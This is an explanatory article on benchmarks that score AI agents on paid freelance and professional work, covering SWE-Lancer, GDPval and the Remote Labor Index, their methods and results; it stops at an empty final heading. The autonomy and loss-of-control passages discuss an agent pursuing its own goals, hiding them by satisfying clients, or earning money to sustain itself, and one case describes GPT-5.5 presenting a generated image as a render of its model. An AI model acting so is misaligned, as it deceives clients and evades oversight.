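# Freelance projects, earnings and accepted work as measures of AI agent autonomy

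## What does it mean to measure an AI agent by paid work?

Paid-work evaluations test AI systems on the kinds of jobs people do for money. A researcher gives the system a client's instructions and files, then checks whether the result would pass as finished work. Three such evaluations appeared in 2025. OpenAI built SWE-Lancer from freelance programming jobs and followed it with GDPval, a set of tasks from 44 occupations whose work is largely digital. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI made the Remote Labor Index (RLI), a set of 240 freelance projects, many of them visual or audio work.

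*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reproduces one of these projects in full. A client wanted marketing material for a new earbud design and ordered five short animations showing the silicone tips, the stem that swaps out for a fresh battery, the charging case, and the left and right markings, plus 3D models of the earbuds and the case. The client supplied five still images to work from. The freelancer who did the job said it took 60 hours, according to *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026). The researchers gave the same order to GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, and the evaluators rejected its work.

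Paid work is harder to score than an exam question. MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in dozens of subjects, is scored against an answer key. SWE-bench is much closer to work. It gives the system a body of code and a description of a bug, then runs tests on the system's fix to check whether the bug is gone, so nobody needs to look at the fix. But automated tests can't determine whether five animations are fit for an advertising campaign. Mazeika and colleagues tried scoring projects against itemised checklists, and found that a deliverable, especially in design, could satisfy the items and still fall short of professional standards. They went back to having people examine the files and compare them with the freelancer's own work.

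### Terms

In this literature, an agent is an AI model that uses tools in a loop. It reads the request, takes an action such as running a command or clicking a button, receives the result, and repeats until it stops or runs out of time. The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies the loop, the tools and the memory. The brief is the client's written description of the work, and the deliverable is the set of files that the agent or freelancer hands over. A reference deliverable is a professional's finished work that evaluators compare with the agent's files.

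Elicitation means trying to get a model's best performance through tools, prompts, time and budget. It matters less on a multiple-choice exam than on work like the earbuds job, where the model can't do much without decent 3D software. Brand and Burnham note that Photoshop and Fusion 360 do not run on the Linux desktop that some of the RLI agents used, so those agents had to use less capable substitutes. GPT-5 completed 1.7% of the RLI projects when it worked through a command line and 0.8% when it used a desktop with mouse and keyboard. That is four successes against two out of 240 projects, so the exact ratio means little.

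Time limits varied much more. The desktop runs in the original study stopped after an hour by default, whereas the 2026 runs in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* could last up to 24 hours per project and included a second agent that criticised the first one's drafts. Each score therefore reflects a model's performance with a particular scaffold and budget, and a low score may be due to the set-up as much as the model.

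### Real, whole, accepted, unaided

By Brand and Burnham's count, the best system in February 2026 matched or beat the professional in 74% of comparisons on GDPval. On RLI, the best system succeeded on 4% of projects. (By July 2026, the top entry on the RLI leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, stood at 15.8%.) The 74% and 4% figures can't both be the share of human work that AI can do. Some of the gap comes from subject matter, since RLI leans towards multimedia and GDPval towards research and writing. The rest is harder to see because "real-world, economically valuable work" combines four properties that a test can have or lack separately.

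A task is real if someone once paid for it, and whole if it ends in a finished product. The result is accepted if a client or expert would take it, and the work is unaided if no human helped the agent.

| | Real | Whole | Accepted | Unaided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer | Yes, from jobs posted on Upwork | Partly: fixes and features for an existing program, or a choice between proposals | By proxy: software tests, or a match with the original manager's choice | Yes |
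| GDPval | Partly: experts wrote the tasks from their own work | Usually a finished document, but only one task out of a job | Indirectly: experts say which deliverable they prefer | Yes, with full instructions |
| RLI | Mostly: past commissions, plus some other work | Yes | Evaluators judge as a reasonable client would | Yes, with full instructions |

SWE-Lancer's tasks have perhaps the strongest claim to being real paid work. Inspect Evals' *SWE-Lancer*, a public re-implementation of the test, contains 463 tasks from postings on the freelance marketplace Upwork, all for the code of one company, Expensify. For *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to write tasks based on their work. OpenAI's accompanying announcement, *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), adds that some of the deliverables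 are existing pieces of work and others are "similarly constructed". Nobody paid for a GDPval task as such. Its dollar value is estimated by multiplying the hours it takes by the median wage in the occupation.

Most RLI projects are past commissions, but the researchers also ordered some custom work and, with the makers' permission, added digital work they found online. The price of a project is what the freelancer earned for it or, failing that, what its maker thought was fair. A score called dollars earned adds up these prices for every project an agent completes acceptably, although the agent is not paid.

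Real projects can also become less realistic when they are turned into test tasks. The RLI team removed company names and logos and rewrote the briefs in a standard layout, though it tried to stay close to the clients' wording. It paid freelancers an average of $41 for each sample of past work, and Brand and Burnham wonder what nuance is lost when the people who supply the tasks have little incentive to preserve it.

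GDPval and RLI differ most in whether their tasks are whole projects. In one GDPval task, as Brand and Burnham summarize it, the system acts as an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer who must prepare a quote for a prospective client. The quote is a complete spreadsheet that someone could send, but preparing it is a small part of an account manager's job. Mazeika and colleagues think such results show how much AI could help workers, but not whether it could complete a project from start to finish.

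A whole project is a stricter test, because good parts don't make up for a bad one. RLI instructed its evaluators to stop and fail a deliverable as soon as they found a flaw that made it unusable. But a project is only part of a job. A freelancer also has to find clients and agree with them on what they want, and an employee has to know how the company does things.

The client who paid for the work does not see the agent's version in any of the three evaluations. RLI comes closest to client review. Its evaluators compare the agent's deliverable with the freelancer's and decide whether it satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's does, and whether "a reasonable client" would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The evaluators also use the freelancer's version to decide which flaws to tolerate, so they forgive a minor omission in the agent's work if the freelancer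 made the same one.

GDPval's experts rank unlabeled deliverables from humans and AIs, and the win-or-tie rate is the share of comparisons in which they prefer the AI's or rate the two as equal. This rate measures preference, which can differ from whether a client would accept the work. When Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts review the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to a human's, the most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", and only about 29% of ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". A client who never saw the better version might well have accepted and paid for the worse one. A loss on GDPval is therefore weaker evidence of unusable work than a failure on RLI is meant to be.

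"Unaided" needs the most care, because people can give an agent a great deal of help before it starts. No human steps in while the agents work. RLI's agents were told not to ask questions, and GDPval runs on a single prompt. But on RLI, the freelancer who had already finished the job supplied the brief and the input files, and reviewers chased up missing material until the package was complete. Somebody with hindsight had worked out what the agent would need to know. Real clients are vaguer, and Brand and Burnham note that human work often involves long exchanges to establish what the client wants and to get feedback on drafts.

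An OpenAI experiment gives some idea of how much this preparation helps. The researchers cut GDPval's prompts to 42% of their length on average, leaving out details such as where in the files to find a figure, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, and struggled in particular to work out the context. The ban on questions, by contrast, puts the agent at a disadvantage, since a freelancer who is unsure about the battery stem can write to the client and the agent can't. The RLI team tried to limit this disadvantage by excluding work that inherently requires contact with the client, so RLI does not test how well an agent handles such contact.

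### Two senses of autonomy

All three evaluations measure autonomy in the sense of how much of a piece of work an agent carries through without human help. That can involve plenty of judgement. On the earbuds job, the agent has to choose the software, decide what each clip should show, notice when a render has gone wrong and find a way round it. But the client, not the agent, decided that there should be earbud animations at all, and RLI's standard prompt instructed agents to "create only the deliverables described" and specified when they were done.

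An agent that set its own goals would be autonomous in a different sense. It might drop the animations and pursue something nobody had asked for, or take the job only as a means to some purpose of its own. There is no obvious reason for this kind of autonomy to increase with the ability to work alone. An agent could do a month's work alone and have no goals beyond the brief, while one that strays from its task might be unable to finish even a logo.

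Paid work tests how autonomously an agent can carry out a client's goal. If the agent departs from that goal, the departure can show up in the score only as a failed project. Scale AI describes an agent that was asked to change the cut of the diamond in a supplied picture of a ring. It ignored the picture and submitted two newly generated images that did not match each other. The agent was probably just incompetent, but the evaluators would have had to give it the same mark if it had understood the request and preferred its own design. An agent with its own aims would be even harder to detect if it found it useful to satisfy the client, because it would pass.

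### What the developers wanted to know

OpenAI says it built GDPval mainly because it hopes that testing directly what models can do will provide evidence about AI's economic effects before adoption data arrive. Economists usually study these effects through adoption rates, usage and GDP growth. Patwardhan and colleagues call these measures lagging indicators, and cite electricity, aeroplanes and computers, which took years or decades to spread. OpenAI describes GDPval as the next step in a progression from exams like MMLU through SWE-bench to SWE-Lancer, each closer to ordinary work, and says it also wants to communicate how AI can help people. OpenAI sells several of the models it tested, which is a reason to read its framing with some caution, though the best performer in the original paper was a competitor's model, Claude Opus 4.1.

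Remote Labor Index (RLI) responds to uncertainty about how much models' fast improvement on tests of knowledge and reasoning carries over into paid work. It aims to provide a standard empirical measure of automation that researchers, policymakers and the public can follow over time. Scale AI says it chose freelance projects because they show most clearly what agents can do on their own, and because a project with a brief, a price and a deliverable makes it possible to test whether the AI can "be the freelancer" rather than an assistant.

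Researchers disagree about how much a high score would prove. Mazeika and colleagues argue that an AI able to do all current remote work, without having been fitted to the test, would probably have skills general enough to take on new jobs as they arose, which a calculator cannot do. Brand and Burnham expect a more modest change even from near-perfect scores on these benchmarks, with people delegating isolated tasks and spending more of their time on planning and checking. The two positions are closer than they look, because Mazeika and colleagues' argument concerns all remote work and RLI covers only part of it. They concede that an agent with a perfect RLI score might still do worse than humans at the kinds of work they left out.

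These purposes are economic, but the results are also read by people concerned about loss of control, a situation in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot reliably stop or correct them. Such a system would have to complete long pieces of work without help and might need money for computing power, so evidence about execution and earnings bears on whether it could sustain itself. AI companies have treated autonomy itself as a safety matter. In early 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card*, the safety document for that model, listed "model autonomy" as a risk category alongside cybersecurity and persuasion. Under OpenAI's rules, it could deploy only models that scored medium or below after safeguards. It rated GPT-4.5 low on model autonomy.

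## How does the Remote Labor Index test whole freelance projects?

RLI's scores depend on two decisions that the researchers made before any agent started work: which commissions to include, and what evaluators should reject.

### From 550 projects to 240

Upwork sorts freelance work into 64 categories, from bookkeeping to game design. Mazeika and colleagues removed the categories that didn't suit a standard test, which left 43 according to their main text and 45 according to their appendix. They then advertised a job in each remaining category and hired 358 freelancers to sell them samples of past work. On average, these freelancers had worked 89 jobs and 2,341 hours on Upwork and earned $23,364 there, or about $10 an hour. The professional standard in RLI is therefore probably closer to an ordinary freelancer's than to an expensive design studio's.

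The freelancers supplied 550 projects. Over several rounds, reviewers asked for sharper copies of blurry images, converted awkward file formats, and discarded projects they couldn't fix. The final 240 projects fall into 23 of Upwork's 64 categories.

Some of the 240 projects were never among the 550, so Scale Labs is slightly off in describing the 240 as the remainder of the 550. The researchers count 207 projects from the job advertisements, seven from freelancers who did custom work or kinds of work not on Upwork's list, and 33 from people whose digital work the team had found online. These add up to 247, so a late check presumably removed seven. With or without those seven, the team kept fewer than four in ten of the freelancers' samples.

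To stay in the set, a project also needed a human deliverable that a reasonable client would accept. This is sensible quality control, but it fixes the human success rate at 100%, whereas real freelancers sometimes misread a brief or hand in poor work. A second freelancer given the same project might well fail to match the first, but RLI has only one human attempt per project, so it can't measure how often that would happen. RLI compares agents with work that had already succeeded, which is a higher standard than the average result of hiring a freelancer.

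### What the researchers left out

The team excluded several kinds of work that it could not turn into a repeatable test:

- work that depends on dealing with the client, such as tutoring or customer support, or on services that the client runs, such as testing a live website
- work that needs a team, such as project management
- open-ended roles, in which a client keeps a freelancer on and there is no single finished product to compare
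- work whose results take time to judge, such as search engine optimisation (changing a website so that it ranks higher in search results)
- deliverables that a web-based viewer can't display, which ruled out desktop applications and back-end development, the part of a website that runs on the server

The Remote Labor Index also excluded physical work, such as local photography, and it excluded most legal work because it contained personal information. The team dropped content writing and related categories as well, reasoning that AI could already do many of those projects.

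Writing projects would have raised the score had they been included, but projects with demanding clients would probably have lowered it, because an agent would have had to ask good questions and adapt when the client changed their mind. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so the automation rate can't be used as even a rough estimate for freelance work as a whole.

About twenty categories that the exclusion rules allowed also ended up with no projects. Bookkeeping, virtual assistance and network administration, for example, are missing from the published list of categories with projects. The largest remaining categories include video, graphic design, computer-aided design (CAD), audio, architecture and game development. Music composition makes up about 6% of the set.

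Mazeika and colleagues argue that RLI still resembles the freelance market. They have decent evidence on project length. In a random sample of 60 Upwork freelancers, 275 completed jobs took about as long on average as the projects in RLI. Their evidence on the kinds of work is weaker. To estimate the mix of work on Upwork, they had a language model sort the names of the site's categories into software, research and writing, and everything else. This method counts a category with few jobs as much as one with many. They acknowledge that software makes up a larger share of actual jobs than the category names suggest. An agent that is good at programming might therefore do better on a random sample of Upwork jobs than on RLI.

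### Hours and prices

The median RLI project took the human professional 11.5 hours, or about a day and a half of work, and the median price was $200. The averages are higher, at 28.9 hours and $632.60, because of a small number of very large commissions, which reach 450 hours and $22,500.

The professionals reported these figures themselves, and many rounded them. When someone gave a range, the team used the midpoint. Hours are missing for 16% of the projects and prices for 5%. The team didn't adjust prices for inflation, although most of the projects with a known date are less than five years old.

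Hours and prices rise together, with a correlation of 0.785 on logarithmic scales, which is some evidence that the freelancers weren't guessing wildly. But the same person usually supplied both numbers, so the correlation can't rule out that freelancers tended to exaggerate both. The hours measure only how long a project took a human, and in the 2026 runs, the Center for AI Safety found that agents were no more likely to fail longer projects than shorter ones.

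### How evaluators reach a verdict

An agent receives the brief, the input files and a list of the file formats that evaluators can open. Evaluators then compare its finished files with the freelancer's on a website that displays dozens of formats, including 3D models and architectural drawings. Scale Labs runs the evaluations, using trained workers and subject experts. The researchers asked evaluators to spend no more than 20 minutes on each comparison, and in the original study the evaluators took 11.4 minutes on average.

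Evaluators were told to think like a "reasonable client" so that their personal taste wouldn't affect the verdict. An evaluator who disliked the colours of an advertisement, for example, was still supposed to accept it if the person who ordered it would take it as the finished job. Training materials also warned evaluators about typical AI mistakes, such as putting nonsense lettering in pictures or delivering an ordinary image file when the client needs vector graphics, which stay sharp at any size.

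Each evaluator then gives a written reason and one of three scores:

| Score | Meaning | Counts as automated? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's work satisfies the brief less well than the freelancer's, or is so much worse that a reasonable client would refuse it | No |
| 2 | It satisfies the brief equally well, and a reasonable client would accept it | Yes |
| 3 | As for 2, and it is better overall than the freelancer's | Yes |

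A majority vote of three independent evaluators decides whether a project counts as a success. Some projects received only two votes, which is enough when the two agree. The researchers then rechecked every success by hand, because a few mistaken passes would have distorted a score so close to zero. Evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time.

The scale combines two questions, whether a client would accept the work and whether it is as good as the freelancer's. Usually both have the same answer. But if an agent produces a decent logo that satisfies the brief slightly less well than the professional one, a client might still happily pay for it, and neither a 1 nor a 2 describes it properly. In 2025, agents probably came this close to professional quality too rarely for the problem to matter much. As they improve, more of the verdicts will depend on how evaluators handle such cases.

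For fewer than 20 projects, evaluators also see a project-specific note. Some notes are instructions to disregard extra features that the freelancer built but the written brief doesn't mention.

### One project from brief to verdict

In one architecture project, the client wanted three designs for an existing bathroom and six ways to furnish the apartment around it. The client supplied twelve files, including a scanned cadastral plan (a drawing from the official property register), a close-up of the bathroom, photographs of the site and a sheet of further measurements. In the brief, the client explained how to read the plan, on which each room has a number and an area in square metres, and specified where the wall-hung toilet had to go.

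For each bathroom design, the client wanted at least three realistic pictures (one from above), a board showing the materials, images of the wall finishes, and the 3D model in two formats. For the apartment, the client wanted six furniture plans with dimensions in feet and inches, although the source plan was metric. The designer then had to choose one of the six and draw four more plans for it, covering the ceiling and lights, the toilet installation, the electrical outlets, and the floor finishes. The client also wanted a clean digital tracing of the original plan, drawn to scale.

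That comes to roughly thirty files, and they all have to describe the same apartment. If the tracing puts a wall in the wrong place, the furniture plans will be wrong too. If the toilet is in one place in the picture and another in the installation plan, a plumber can't rely on either.

The Center for AI Safety gave this project to GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of the new bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator instead of rendering it from its 3D model. The 3D model was malformed and had no surface textures. The picture alone might have impressed an evaluator, but the client had also asked for the model, so evaluators had to open it, and the mismatch was then obvious.

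Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 did better, producing more accurate floor plans and more detailed 3D models. The Center judges Fable 5's version the strongest of the three, but says a client would not accept it as finished work.

The engagement ring project had a similar result. The client wanted the emerald-cut stone replaced with a marquise, a long oval with pointed ends. Fable 5's ring looked much better than earlier agents' attempts, but on closer inspection the prongs, the small claws that hold the stone, were crudely rounded. A jeweller would notice this even if a casual viewer might not, and the client was paying for a design that a jeweller could use.

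### The Elo score

The automation rate gives no partial credit, so GPT-5.5's malformed bathroom and Fable 5's much better one both count as zero. Agents that fail nearly every project can therefore improve a great deal without raising the rate. RLI's second measure, the Elo score, is meant to capture this kind of progress. Elo scores come from chess, where players gain or lose points depending on whom they beat or lose to.

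To produce Elo scores, an evaluator compares two agents' work on the same project, using the freelancer's version as a guide. The evaluator judges which deliverable is closer to something a reasonable client would accept and which has the higher overall quality. The first judgment decides the comparison if at least one agent failed the project, and the second decides it if both succeeded. Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 would both fail the bathroom project, but Fable 5 should still win the comparison and raise its Elo score.

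The researchers then fit a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn many pairwise results into one ranking. Every agent gets a single number, and the difference between two numbers gives the chance that one beats the other:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400))

A lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning a comparison. The researchers include comparisons with the freelancers' own deliverables in the same calculation and shift the scale so that the human baseline is 1,000. An agent could eventually score above 1,000 by producing better work than the professionals.

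At launch, Elo scores ran from 411 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 509 for Manus, a general-purpose agent from the company Butterfly Effect. By the Elo formula, Manus would win about 64% of comparisons with Gemini. The automation rate provides much less evidence for comparing them, since it reflects only six successes for Manus and two for Gemini. Elo can also distinguish agents with the same automation rate, or rank agents in a different order. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each completed 2.1% of the projects, but Grok 4 scored 468 and Sonnet 4.5 scored 441. ChatGPT agent had a lower automation rate than either but scored 454, above Sonnet 4.5.

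These numbers are uncertain, partly because the researchers compared each pair of agents on a median of 25 projects, and on as few as 10. Evaluators also found the choice between agents harder than a simple pass or fail. They gave the same answer 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance, though one preferred the first agent and another the second in only 5.9% of cases.

A single Elo score per agent also cannot reproduce every comparison. By the formula, Manus's score of 509 against the human score of 1,000 implies about a 5.6% chance of success, more than twice its actual success rate of 2.5%. The scores are fitted to comparisons between agents as well as comparisons with humans, and they seem to overestimate how well agents do against humans. Elo is better for ranking agents than for estimating how often a client would accept their work.

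Mazeika and colleagues concluded from the Elo scores that models were improving steadily and that newer ones generally ranked higher. The launch ranking only weakly supports this. Manus ranked first, though most of its work dates from June 2025, before GPT-5 or Sonnet 4.5 was released. Both of those models also ranked below ChatGPT agent, which came out in July. Manus is a product built around AI models, so its lead may come as much from its software as from the models. Stronger evidence of progress came later, when the automation rate began to rise.

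### The automation rates so far

Manus set the first record in October 2025 at 2.5%. By February 2026 the best score was 4.17%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the company's Cowork software. In July the Center for AI Safety published results for three newer models: 6.25% for GPT-5.5, 8.33% for Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Fable 5. In the latest scores, from 10 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 is first at 41.3%, according to the top five places reproduced in *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), an article on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen.

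| Published | Agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.83% | 2 |
| | ChatGPT agent | 1.25% | 3 |
| | GPT-5 | 1.67% | 4 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 | 2.08% | 5 |
| | Manus | 2.50% | 6 |
| Between launch and July 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 1.25% | 3 |
| | GPT-5.2 (better of two settings) | 2.50% | 6 |
| | Manus 1.6 Max | 2.92% | 7 |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.75% | 9 |
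| | Claude Opus 4.6 with Cowork | 4.17% | 10 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 15 |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 20 |
| | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Leaderboard of 10 November 2026 | Gemini Argon 4 (Google) | 17.1% | 41 |
| | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The last column is calculated from the published percentages, which seem to cover all 240 projects. The team released ten of these to the public and kept 230 private so that future models could not train on them. Scale Labs says that the leaderboard uses only the private ones, but the percentages match whole numbers of projects out of 240, and many match no whole number out of 230. The ten public projects are too few to explain the rise, because Fable 5.2 would still have completed 89 others even if it had passed all ten.

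Fable 5 also has an earlier published score of 16.1%, which Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 464* in early July. (Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the model.) That score covered only 218 projects because, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the US government restricted access to Fable 5 before the team could evaluate the other 22. If Fable 5 had failed all 22, it would have scored 14.6%, still well ahead of every other model at the time. The 16.1% score is consistent with 35 successes in 218 projects, and the later 15.8% with 38 in 240, so Fable 5 apparently passed three of the remaining 22.

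A newer model doesn't always do better. Gemini 3 Pro completed three projects, half as many as the original Manus. The 2026 runs also had more time and better tools, so the rise isn't due only to better models.

The November record depends on a single model. Fable 5.2 completed 99 projects, while the second-place model, Opus 5.5, completed 51 and Fable 5.2's predecessor, Fable 5.1, completed 43. Without Fable 5.2, the best score would have risen from 15.8% in July to 21.3% in November, which is solid progress but a much smaller jump. The result would be easier to trust as a measure of the whole field if other developers' models also scored near 40%.

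*The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026), published the day after that leaderboard, lists "completing entire remote-work projects unassisted" among AI's "high-maturity labor capabilities". Fable 5.2 can do this some of the time, but a client who gave it one of these 240 projects at random would be more likely to reject the result than to accept it.

According to Welingelichte Kringen, the Center for AI Safety wrote on X that the score doubles every three months. This is right on average, since the score rose from 2.5% to about 40% in just over twelve months, which is four doublings. However, it less than doubled in the first four months. The Dutch article also points out that the pace can't last, because the score can't go above 100%. It can double only once more, to about 83%.

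## What does GDPval measure, and how do models score on it?

GDPval started from US economic statistics and narrowed from sectors to occupations to individual tasks, whereas RLI started from projects that freelancers had already sold.

### Choosing the occupations

Patwardhan and colleagues took the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US gross domestic product in the second quarter of 2024. In each sector, they looked for the five mainly digital occupations with the highest total earnings. They found only four in retail trade, so GDPval covers 44 occupations.

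The researchers used O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database of the tasks in each occupation, to decide which occupations were mainly digital. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, labelled each task as digital or not. The researchers then weighted the tasks by O\*NET's ratings of their relevance, importance and frequency, and kept occupations in which digital tasks made up at least 60% of the total by weight. OpenAI describes this threshold as a starting point. To check the labels, the researchers compared them with an established economic classification of work. As expected, occupations with more digital tasks scored higher on non-routine mental work and lower on manual work.

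The rule admitted software developers, lawyers and accountants, but also less obvious occupations such as registered nurses, recreation workers and supervisors of police officers. Up to 40% of the weighted tasks in a qualifying occupation can be physical, and GDPval tests none of those. It can test only a nurse's paperwork, such as a care plan.

The limit of five occupations per sector also hides large differences in total earnings. General and operations managers in the US earn a total of $477 billion a year and concierges earn $1.8 billion, yet both occupations contribute the same number of tasks. The 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year, but a GDPval score gives each one equal weight regardless of its share.

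Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, reject this way of choosing tasks. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields where the best models pay off most, such as chip design and quantitative trading, so they think a test of frontier models should concentrate on those fields. Their benchmark leaves out government, real estate and insurance, and the best model scores 12% on it. This narrower selection is reasonable for tracking the most advanced models, but GDPval's broader selection, which includes jobs such as concierge, is more useful for someone who wants to know how AI might affect office work in general.

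### Writing and pricing the tasks

OpenAI accepted fewer than one in ten of the professionals who applied to write tasks. Applicants needed at least four years of experience in the occupation and had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz. Those accepted wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 in all. OpenAI has published the prompts and input files for five tasks per occupation, and the scores in the original paper come from these 220 tasks.

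Each task consists of a request, often with input files, and the expert's finished work. An OpenAI model screened the draft tasks for problems, such as a task that seemed to take only five minutes, but the expert could overrule it. Human reviewers then read each task at least three times, and five times on average. One reviewer had to come from the same occupation as the expert and confirm that a colleague could complete the task with the material supplied.

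That requirement is fair to the model, but it also excludes work that depends on knowing a particular company or its customers. OpenAI told the experts to leave out confidential and personal information, and they replaced any that remained with invented data. Experts later rated 89% of the public tasks as well specified and 8% as underspecified.

GDPval's tasks cover less of each occupation than the paper's summary might suggest. Patwardhan and colleagues say GDPval covers the majority of O\*NET's "work activities", which are broad headings such as analysing information, and the public tasks involve 26 of the 41. O\*NET also lists specific tasks, apparently about 33 for each of these occupations, and the public set covers 208 of these 1,470 tasks, or 14%.

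A task's price is its hours times the occupation's median hourly wage, so a five-hour task at $40 an hour would be worth $200. The task writer estimated the hours, and reviewers checked and sometimes corrected the estimate. According to the paper's cost analysis, the public tasks take about seven hours (404 minutes) and are worth $361 on average. Its summary table gives a mean of 9.5 hours and a median of five for the same tasks, so the seven-hour figure is only a rough guide. The researchers acknowledge that the prices are probably too low, because people with 14 years of experience usually earn more than the median.

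### A reservations manual for a golf club

Patwardhan and colleagues reproduced one task on a conference poster. The agent plays a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii. The concierges handle reservations for the hale club, a secondary membership that lets new and prospective members stay on the property while they buy or build a home there. The agent has to write the team's standard procedure for these reservations as a PDF that covers every step, includes screenshots, looks professionally branded, and works both in print and on screen.

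The request comes with two Word documents, one listing the steps of a reservation and the other containing the screenshots. The agent therefore only has to match the steps to the screenshots, write clear instructions and lay out a good document. It doesn't have to find out how the club's booking software works, which is probably the hardest part for anyone new to the job.

A second expert from the same occupation then receives the request, the two Word documents and two or more unlabelled finished PDFs, one of them made by a human. The expert ranks the PDFs by how well they fulfil the request, with ties allowed, and writes down the reasons. A screenshot beside the wrong step, for example, would be a good reason to rank a PDF lower. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, compared with 11 minutes for RLI's evaluators.

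For the original results, the researchers collected three deliverables from each model for each task and had three experts judge each deliverable, giving nine verdicts per task and 1,980 per model. They removed model names from the files but did not change the writing style, so the experts may sometimes have guessed which version came from an AI. For example, OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

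### The scores since 2025

Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the original study of September 2025, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with human experts. Patwardhan and colleagues first described this as "just over half the tasks" and corrected it to "just under half" in a later version. Claude did especially well on layout and visual style, while GPT-5 was strong on accuracy and following instructions. Models did best on tasks that take a human less than two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as the tasks got longer.

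Scores also depended on the type of file. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 had a win rate of 48% on PowerPoint presentations but only 14% on plain text, compared with 22% for GPT-5 on plain text. It is surprising that language models did worst on plain text. Part of the explanation may be that good formatting can't help a plain-text answer. But the text tasks also come from different occupations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the format.

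The experts' written reasons give some idea of what went wrong. In the later version of the paper, Gemini 2.5 Pro left out a requested deliverable in 7.8% of its samples, and GPT-5 in 1.4%. Experts cited factual errors in only 2% to 3% of samples for each of the four models analysed. For Claude, the specific faults in the table add up to about 15% of samples, although it lost 52% of its comparisons. In many of those losses, the expert probably found nothing clearly wrong and just thought the human's work was better.

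The researchers fixed some of GPT-5's formatting errors with a prompt telling it to convert its documents into images and look at them before submitting. It had been checking its work this way in 15% of runs, and the prompt raised that to 97%. Stray black squares, which had appeared in more than half of its PDFs, disappeared, and its win rate rose by five percentage points. The share of its PowerPoint files with glaring formatting errors fell only from 86% to 64%. Giving GPT-5 more time to reason raised its win rate by up to 6.1 points. OpenAI also trained an experimental version of GPT-5 to do better on GDPval and says its performance improved, so a higher score can come from training on this kind of task as well as from a generally better model.

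Scores rose quickly after that. The 74% that Brand and Burnham reported in February 2026 was GPT-5.2 Pro's score. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) has the newest official scores, with GPT-5.5 leading at 84.9%.

| Published | Model | Win-or-tie rate |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% |
| By February 2026 | GPT-5.2 (highest reasoning setting) | 71% |
| | GPT-5.2 Pro | 74% |
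| April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |
| | Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| | GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| | GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |

The more expensive version of OpenAI's model no longer scores higher. GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI sells for harder questions, scored 82.3%, slightly below the ordinary GPT-5.5. Small differences between scores this high may not mean much, particularly since, as Brand and Burnham point out, it is unclear how many experts judged each deliverable after the original study. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for its September 2026 flagship, lists no GDPval score, though OpenAI may have published one elsewhere.

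Patwardhan and colleagues treat a win-or-tie rate of 50% as parity with the experts. True parity is somewhat higher because ties count in the model's favour. If two equally good professionals tied 14% of the time, each would win 43% of the comparisons and have a win-or-tie rate of 57%. GPT-5.2 Pro is well above that, at 74%. It won 60% of its comparisons, tied 14% and lost 26%, so the expert graders preferred its work more than twice as often as the human's. The ordinary GPT-5.2 won 50% and tied 21%, which puts it three points behind Pro on the combined rate but ten points behind on outright wins.

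### GDPval-AA

A claim that a model "leads GDPval" may refer to GDPval-AA, a separate version run on the public tasks by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Artificial Analysis gives every model the same scaffold. An AI judge (Gemini 3 Pro in early 2026) compares two models' deliverables for the same task and picks the better one. Artificial Analysis converts the results into Elo scores.

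Unlike RLI's Elo scale, GDPval-AA has no human baseline, so its scores only compare models with each other. If all the models improved equally, the gaps between their Elo scores would stay the same, but their official win-or-tie rates would rise.

The two tests are still related. Claude Opus 4.6 was well ahead of GPT-5.2 on GDPval-AA in February 2026, and Brand and Burnham thought it might therefore beat 74% on the official test. That was a sensible guess, but an Elo lead can't be converted into a win-or-tie rate. GDPval-AA also reaches people who have never heard of it, because it was one of ten tests that Artificial Analysis averaged into its widely quoted Intelligence Index, as OpenAI noted in April. (OpenAI has an automated grader of its own for the public tasks, but recommends human experts.)

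### Removing the context

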